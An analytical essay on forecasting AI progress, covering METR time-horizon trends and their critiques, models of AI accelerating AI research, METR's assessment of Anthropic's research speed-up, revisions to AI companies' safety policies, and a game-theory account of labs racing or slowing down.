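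The formula rests on the idea that a series of technologies, each following its own S-curve, can look like one long exponential. Ge and colleagues prove this for a product of evenly spaced S-curves. The product first grows exponentially, then more slowly each time a component levels off, and stops growing when the last one levels off. On this view, scaling up base models drove the early growth, reasoning drove later growth as the gains from scaling slowed, and the trend needs another breakthrough of the same size to continue.

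The statistical support for a plateau was thin. The single S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but these errors were calculated from horizons in minutes. Missing a 170-minute model by 10% adds 289 to the sum, while giving an early GPT-4 twice its five-minute horizon adds only 25. The comparison therefore favors a curve that bends to fit the last few models of 2025. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives early models equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that they measured fit on the same data they used for fitting, and that their models have more parameters. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative and did not claim to have refuted METR.

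New models passed the ceiling almost at once. METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, before the preprint's date, but that model was not among the 15. Eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is well above three hours. The two-part model lasted longer because its predictions matched the exponential's until July. The November update also counts against it, since Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons on tasks with checkable answers were still growing exponentially.

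What survives is the point that the data cannot rule out a plateau. If x is the value that an exponential would have and K is the ceiling, the S-curve's value is

x / (1 + x/K)

When the exponential has reached a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is only 9% below it, while METR's intervals often span a factor of two in each direction. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon on the S-curve would reach half its ceiling about 13 months later, yet a plateau that close would be almost invisible on the chart. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached a similar conclusion from a statistical reanalysis.

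METR doesn't fit S-curves because of the same weakness. With data from only the early part of the curve, tiny differences in the data give wildly different ceilings, so the failure of a three-hour ceiling is not evidence for or against a ceiling of three months. The idea of a relay of technologies also fits Epoch AI's result quite well, because in both analyses reasoning models took over as the source of growth in late 2024. The analyses disagree about how long reasoning can sustain that growth, and Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the technology, not the curve, can settle that.

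### How well METR knows the hours

METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relies on estimates for the rest. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Errors this large push the newest results upwards, because the tasks listed as longest are mostly ones whose length was overestimated. One correction lowers the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

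There are also few tasks of the lengths that matter most. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a forum post, counted just 14 tasks in the first series that took one to four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving.

Opus 4.6 shows the effect on a single model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its time horizon a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and attributes the width to a shortage of tasks the model could not do. When METR tried reasonable alternative analyses, leaving out the public tasks cut the estimate from 12 hours to a little over 7, mostly because of five machine-learning tasks. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved cut it to 9 hours, even though that is a better performance, because it makes the fitted curve steeper and a steeper curve crosses 50% sooner. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably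 measure horizons above 16 hours with that set of tasks, which is why the November update needed longer ones.

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and estimates difficulty at each length from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose by nearly the same amount with each doubling elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps on METR's chart. The paper's two models predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's curve on all 12 of the paper's scores.

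This flat stretch may explain some of the apparent speed-up, but probably not all of it. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, so its successors had to cross the flat stretch, where they would have gained minutes easily. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling every 3.7 months on the steep part of the scale. The ECI and the mathematics index also sped up, and neither uses human times.

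Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling got almost exactly METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a better measure of ability than of task length. They accept that growth so far has been exponential, but see no reason why tasks longer than today's maximum of about 30 hours should follow the same relation between length and difficulty. Anyone who extends the line to tasks of a month or a year also extrapolates that relation, which nobody has measured at those lengths.

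### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Most of these problems affect the height of the line more than its steepness. If every human time were wrong by the same factor c, every horizon would be wrong by that factor, and

log(c · h) = log c + log h

so the whole line would move up or down on a logarithmic chart and the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can change the slope.

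*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people shifts horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the attempts in which people failed raises them by 28% to 47%.

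METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If so, those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true horizon has been growing faster than the chart shows. This has not been tested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

Moss's analysis has the same structure. Tasks of equal length vary a lot in difficulty, and after allowing for this, he estimates that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too high. Correcting the error delays the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by no more than about a year, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months at four months each. The error therefore matters much less for forecasting when the horizon will be a hundred times longer than for judging what a model can do today.

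### Tasks that need judgement

The slope of the trend may not hold for other kinds of work. For the November update, METR added open-ended tasks that matter for AI research. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. METR had found earlier that success rates are substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when it only has to pass an automatic check.

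Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is large in ordinary work too. He converted models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons at 80% success and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. The converted horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, so the gap widened. A constant gap would be another error in the level, which a forecaster could correct for, but a widening gap means a different slope. Four months is a short period, though, and the staff chose which tasks to give to AI, so a change in what they tried could look like slow progress.

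### Constant growth between changes of method

In February 2025, a one-year forecast of time horizons depended heavily on recognising that the trend had changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. Extending the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025 for a year gives 3.3 hours, while a four-month doubling time gives 8 hours. The following February, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval that starts at 5.3 hours and so includes the 8-hour forecast but not the 3.3-hour one. METR had mentioned the faster rate as a possibility in its original report, but had only six models to support it.

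The growth rate was roughly constant in the years before reasoning models, and it has been roughly constant at a different value in the two years since. The average of the two rates fits neither period well. Progress on WeirdML did not change pace, which suggests that the growth rate depends on the training method, since the old rate seems to have continued on tasks that developers had not targeted with the new training.

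That makes the next change of method the main risk to a forecast, and one break in seven years is too little evidence to estimate how often such breaks happen. By Lindy's rule, counting from 2024, the chance of another within two years is close to one half. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' compute and can no longer grow faster than the total. The compute trend that OpenAI described in 2018 ended after a similar one-off catch-up. METR's figures showed no such slowdown by November 2026. Growth could instead speed up if AI does part of the research itself, which METR went to Anthropic to measure for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

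## AI that speeds up AI research

AI models had begun to do part of the work of improving AI models, and METR went to Anthropic to measure this cause of growth, which older trend lines did not include. Unlike a recession or an export ban, this feedback makes the growth rate depend on the level the series has already reached. Taking logarithms and yearly differences, the usual fix for a rising average, does not make the series stationary, because the differences themselves drift.

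### A growth equation with AI in it

Cunningham and colleagues start from the economist Charles Jones's equation for research. It has the same form as the one for better methods in the model of a compute slowdown, with all research effort, R, in place of experimental compute:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how much harder new ideas become to find. Research effort used to mean people and their experiments. If AI adds to it, effort also rises with A:

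R = X · A^θ

X stands for staff and computing power, and θ for the strength of AI's help. Substituting this into the first equation and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = X^λ · A^(λθ − β)

If λθ is smaller than β, growth fades as A rises. If the two are equal, growth is steady, and if λθ is larger, growth speeds up even with a fixed staff and stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this last case self-sustaining acceleration.

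The table shows A over four years. A starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate that would triple it in a year. X stays fixed, and λ and β are both 0.4.

| AI's help | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (θ = 0) | 2.5 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 13 |
| Weak (θ = 0.5) | 2.7 | 6.2 | 13 | 23 |
| Exactly enough (θ = 1) | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Strong (θ = 1.5) | 3.5 | 18 | 217 | 38,000 |

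The four cases are hard to tell apart after one year but differ widely after four. In the last row, A becomes infinite after about 4.6 years, as world population does in von Foerster's curve. No real quantity becomes infinite, so θ would have to fall at some point.

Growth in algorithmic efficiency has not faded, because X has grown too. If X grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of A settles at λn/(β − λθ), which is n/(1 − θ) when λ and β are equal. If θ is also 0.5, A ends up growing steadily at twice the rate it would without AI, so a doubled growth rate is not in itself a sign of a runaway process.

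### How strong the loop is

To estimate θ, Cunningham and colleagues split it into the number of ECI points a model gains when efficiency improves and the amount each extra point adds to research effort. They estimate that a tenfold efficiency gain adds 15 points. They take λ/β to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have both been tripling each year. On these figures, the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by about 15%.

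Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real gain in productivity has been about 9% a point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, gave engineers no clear gain. By spring 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is 9% a point, which makes θ about 0.56, a little over half the value required for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but also that the return per point has been rising.

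### Limited compute and growth spurts

θ can also fall. One reason is that researchers need chips for their experiments as well as ideas. Suppose that research effort is the square root of labour times experimental compute. A hundred times more AI labour then yields ten times the effort on the same chips. If labour and chips work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, the extra labour yields nothing. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to find out from relative prices which case is closer to the truth was inconclusive. Fixed compute would also cut off the improvements that help only at larger scale.

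Another reason is that AI is better at some parts of the work than at others. Suppose training consists of two processes, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only the second. If AI makes the second process ten times more efficient, total compute falls from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain. Even with further improvements to that process, the total gain cannot exceed 2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up sharply, as it would in a self-sustaining acceleration, and then stalls because AI cannot improve the other process.

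An experiment by METR fits this pattern. AI agents had to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human volunteers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

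Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

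The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. A chart reproduced in the Chinese outlet 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) shows it rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

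The 15 points a year are close to the public ECI's pace since the first reasoning models, so METR's estimate describes a second jump on top of the one in 2024. That estimate depends heavily on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

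When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would probably make 1.9 an overestimate, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make 1.4 too low. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

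METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from AI, and that other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. Most of the reasons for the 80% estimate are not public. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

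A second document gives some idea of how much a redaction can hide. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

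### How one report moved a forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, had revised its forecasts twice in 2026 before METR's report came out. The first revision was to the date of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its software engineers than its AI coding tools. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon he thought was needed from three years to one. Over ten doublings, the first change alone brings the date forward by 15 months. The second removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

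By August the group had come to distrust time horizons as a basis for forecasts. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. They used (uplift − 1), since an uplift of 1 means no help. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from spring 2026, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4 at the start of the year and 1.6 a few months later. By that estimate, (uplift − 1) rose from 0.4 to 0.6, which implies a doubling about every five months if the rise took three. The timelines forecast in August were only slightly shorter than those forecast in April.

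On 10 November the group moved much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's ratio of 1.9, which is 0.9 above the old rate, and credited AI with 80% of the excess:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup at least this large by November 2026 below 4%.

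The 1.7 figure is only as reliable as its two inputs, so the table repeats the calculation for other ratios that METR reported and for a smaller share due to AI.

| METR's ratio | If AI caused 50% of the excess | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest across analysis choices) | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.9 (highest across analysis choices) | 1.95 | 2.52 |

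With all developers included, the speed-up is about 1.3 at most. That is close to what some careful outsiders had expected. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

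| Method | What it continues | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | The model's own feedback | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | The recent pace of progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | The rate at which each point has come to add more | July or December 2027 |
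| Automation levels | Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of uplift | An exponential | Mid-2028 |

A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson also gives a date in 2027, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration. All the group's forecasters now think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously thought there was an even chance of it arriving before 2029.

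The dates agree to within about 16 months, but the methods are not independent. Most depend on the same year of data from the same company, so by the test of recurrence they count as little more than one case. The earliest date is also the most fragile. Runs with a speed-up of 1.7 made up less than 4% of even the most aggressive forecast, so either the group is relying on its model for outcomes to which it gave the lowest probability, or the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but could not reach a firm conclusion.

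Other forecasters also changed their forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many sceptics remain. Since most of these people were reacting to the same report, the shift adds little independent evidence.

### One company and one kind of task

Anthropic is a single case, and it chose to invite METR while preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Evidence from OpenAI partly addresses this concern. In July 2026, OpenAI stated that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues read this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to research. But the figure measures use, and a company can use a tool heavily without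 getting much faster.

The benchmarks behind AECI mostly have clear goals and checkable answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts how far the result carries over to messier work. This may not matter much for the feedback loop, which needs only the abilities that help to improve algorithms, and those are often easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Software and mathematics would then advance quickly while messier work lagged, and extrapolating AECI would be a poor guide to the economy at large.

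METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most important reply to the argument that limited compute will constrain acceleration, and the hardest to assess, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

There is plenty of evidence on productivity inside laboratories, but most of it is poor. Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, all the standard economic models imply that coding agents have at least doubled a researcher's output. In one such model, output is a weighted product of coding and other work. If coding has a weight of one third, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output. Others at METR disagree, and the premise is doubtful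 because AI may simply write longer code.

Surveys are even weaker evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the report's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people are poor judges of their own speed-up. A 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that AI made experienced developers less productive.

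Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If compute and better methods contributed equally to progress before, and compute still grows at the old pace, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally to finding those methods, that takes nine times the labour. Her range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to about 10 because the easy ideas are found first. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

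Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, and it suggests that the reports are not absurd. But her calculation squares METR's ratio, which is uncertain. With a ratio of 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give a pace for methods of 1.8 and a labour uplift of about 3. Even the reported 12 does not imply a self-sustaining loop. A rise from 4 in April to 12 in the autumn, while AECI gained some 14 points, is about 8% per point, roughly half of the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires.

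### Forecasting a growth rate that moves

A total can grow at a rising rate even when none of its parts does. In figures from Todd (2026), *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, combined revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. The total's growth speeds up because the faster company makes up more of it each year, and it will stop speeding up when that company makes up most of the total. Before inferring feedback from a total, a forecaster should check whether growth in any of its parts has accelerated.

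The growth rate gives an earlier warning than the level. In the first table, the strong-help case is only 15% ahead of steady growth after one year, but its growth rate is already 28% higher. The extra growth is 0.13 orders of magnitude a year, still smaller than the yearly shock of 0.2 in the worked example on stationarity. After two years the growth rate is 78% higher, which should be visible. But the curve then becomes infinite in about two and a half years, so there is little time to act on the warning.

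Forecasters can also state their predictions in advance. One version of Lifland and colleagues' model assumes that AI sped up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November. If that was a one-time jump, the figure in May 2027 should still be about 1.7. If the figure rises by a fixed amount every six months, it should be about 2.2. If the part above 1 grows by the same factor every six months, it should be about 3.5. These predictions differ enough that a repeat of METR's assessment could distinguish them, if Anthropic allows one. However, Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the relevant abilities are "getting harder to measure".

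Better data would improve forecasts more than better curve-fitting would. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both, as a cheap substitute for an experiment.

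Until such data exist, a forecast more than a year or so ahead has to be conditional. It can give separate paths for a feedback loop that fades, holds steady or compounds, and state the staff, compute and strength of AI's help that each path assumes. Lifland and colleagues' forecast already assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September, but whether companies do so can't be extrapolated from a growth rate, because it depends on their decisions.

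## What AI companies do

Whether an AI company slows down is hard to extrapolate, because a few executives make that decision while watching their rivals. Much else that companies do is routine enough to extrapolate.

### Releases and lags

AI companies release new models often enough for a forecaster to measure the gaps between them. From Claude 3 in March 2024 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic replaced its best model eight times. The first four gaps averaged 111 days and the last four averaged 65. A forecaster could use these figures to predict the next release to within a few weeks, but they are a poor guide to the tenth release from now because the average gap has shortened.

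Release dates also cover only the models a company makes public. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment of Anthropic was the day most employees gained access to a model, since Anthropic never released some of its models. A company can release models at a steady pace while the gap between its internal and public models changes.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones can also be measured. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. The lag in general ability may differ.

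Even if the lag in months stays constant, the gap in ability widens when the frontier advances faster. The best score on the ECI has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a lag of 6.5 months would be worth about 8 points. If the frontier sped up to 28 points a year with the same lag, the gap would be 15 points. The lag also depends on the choices of both closed and open developers. If closed developers kept their best models to themselves, the measured lag would shrink even though the real lag had not.

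### Nine versions of one safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that sets safeguards for the company's models according to the dangers they pose. In the first version, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the date of every revision since.

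| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | Original policy, with the promise to pause |
| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | Full tests after six months of improvements instead of three, or after a fourfold rise in effective compute; no tests fixed in advance; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | Drops the promise to define the next safety level's tests ahead of time |
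| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | Drops the promise to pause; adds regular risk reports and outside review |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | Redefines the AI-research threshold; adds that Anthropic may pause anyway |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | Lets the trust that helps oversee Anthropic request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
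| 26 May 2026 | 3.3 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | Narrows the AI-research threshold; fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff; Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted something |

Anthropic took 29 months to reach the fifth version of its policy and 19 weeks to publish the next four. In May 2026, anyone could have forecast another revision. Its content would have been much harder to forecast, although the changes do have a direction. Anthropic has replaced promises to act in a fixed way with promises to report, explain and let others check. A forecast based only on the looser requirements for action would therefore miss the stricter requirements for disclosure.

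Anthropic attributes the 2026 rewrite to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Firstpost reports that in a press statement the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

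Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the rewrite abandons many earlier commitments, including a commitment not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, replies that the mistake was making such specific commitments. Both accounts imply that the 2023 policy was a bad guide to what the company would do in 2026.

### Three companies, fewer than three cases

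OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The April 2025 revision lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework's tracked risks.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from May 2024. In the February 2025 version, Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a risk similar to the one OpenAI had dropped five months earlier.

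By February 2026, all three companies had made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. They moved in opposite directions on which risks to cover.

The three companies' moves in the same direction are weaker evidence of a recurring pattern than three independent cases would be, because each company was responding to the others. Anthropic gave competition as a reason. By the earlier formula for correlated observations, three cases with an assumed correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.5 independent ones. The nine versions of Anthropic's policy add little evidence, because they all come from one company.

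### A threshold that needs judgement

Even a precise rule may not determine what a company does. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, its models cross the threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration", a criterion with three parts.

1. Capabilities improve twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever did over at least three model generations without such help.
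2. It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
3. Continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold, and at twice the rate it grows 81-fold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private report, which would mean 76-fold growth in this example. No available measurement can distinguish 76 from 81. METR's own range for the speed-up on Anthropic's capability index is 1.5 to 2.8, which would mean growth of between 27-fold and about 470-fold.

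The other two parts depend on the words "plausible" and "seems likely". The July revision also settled, in the company's favour, how to treat AI that only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have halved without AI, and AI restored it to its old pace, AI would be doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because the trend might simply continue.

METR questioned Anthropic's judgement about automated research twice in 2026. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support the conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk from automated R&D. In November, METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

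Others interpreted the same rule differently. In its stock-market filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

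Crossing the threshold would require Anthropic to get an outside review if it has significantly redacted the risk report, but would not automatically stop the company's work. Anthropic commits to delaying development only if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Otherwise the chief executive and McCandlish decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, with the board's approval if the case relies heavily on what rivals are doing. Even a forecaster who knew the rule and every measurement would need to know how Anthropic's leaders judge its rivals to predict whether it would delay.

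### The calls to slow down

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, because authoritarian countries would keep going, but by September he was asking for a slowdown.

In August OpenAI had already said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. OpenAI launched Astra in September.

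Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk agreed the same day. The four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

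Endorsing a slowdown is easy, so the companies' later actions matter more. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, that Altman promised the same, and that OpenAI postponed its stock-market listing, citing its safety work. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace can't show whether the essay had any effect, because most of the year it measured came before September.

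Anthropic took the clearest step eleven weeks after the essay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has put off pretraining its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. The delay alone does not stop Anthropic from improving existing models with reinforcement learning. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the legislation Amodei wants alongside the delay, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

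### A game with two companies

A simple game shows how companies can race for years and then change course within a day. Two companies each choose to slow down or race. The table gives one company's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two AI companies, a company that races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed. Their choices are easy to forecast because neither company's choice depends on what it believes about the other.

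Now change only the 4, the payoff from racing while the rival slows. A company that races alone might lose staff who resign in protest, or lose customers after an accident. Suppose the payoff falls to 2.5. Racing is still the best reply to a racing rival, but slowing is now the best reply to one that slows. If q is the probability that the company gives to its rival slowing, then slowing pays when

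3q + 1(1 − q) > 2.5q + 2(1 − q)

which means q must exceed 2/3. If T stands for the changed payoff, the condition is q > 1/(4 − T). With T at 3 or above, no belief about the rival justifies slowing. At 2.9 the company must be 91% sure that the rival will slow, and at 2 it need only be 50% sure.

T could therefore fall from 4 to 2.5 over several years without any visible change in behaviour, because each company expects the other to race. A public promise that raises q from 50% to 80% would then lead both to stop racing. A trend line fitted to their past behaviour would miss this change because the record would contain no sign of it.

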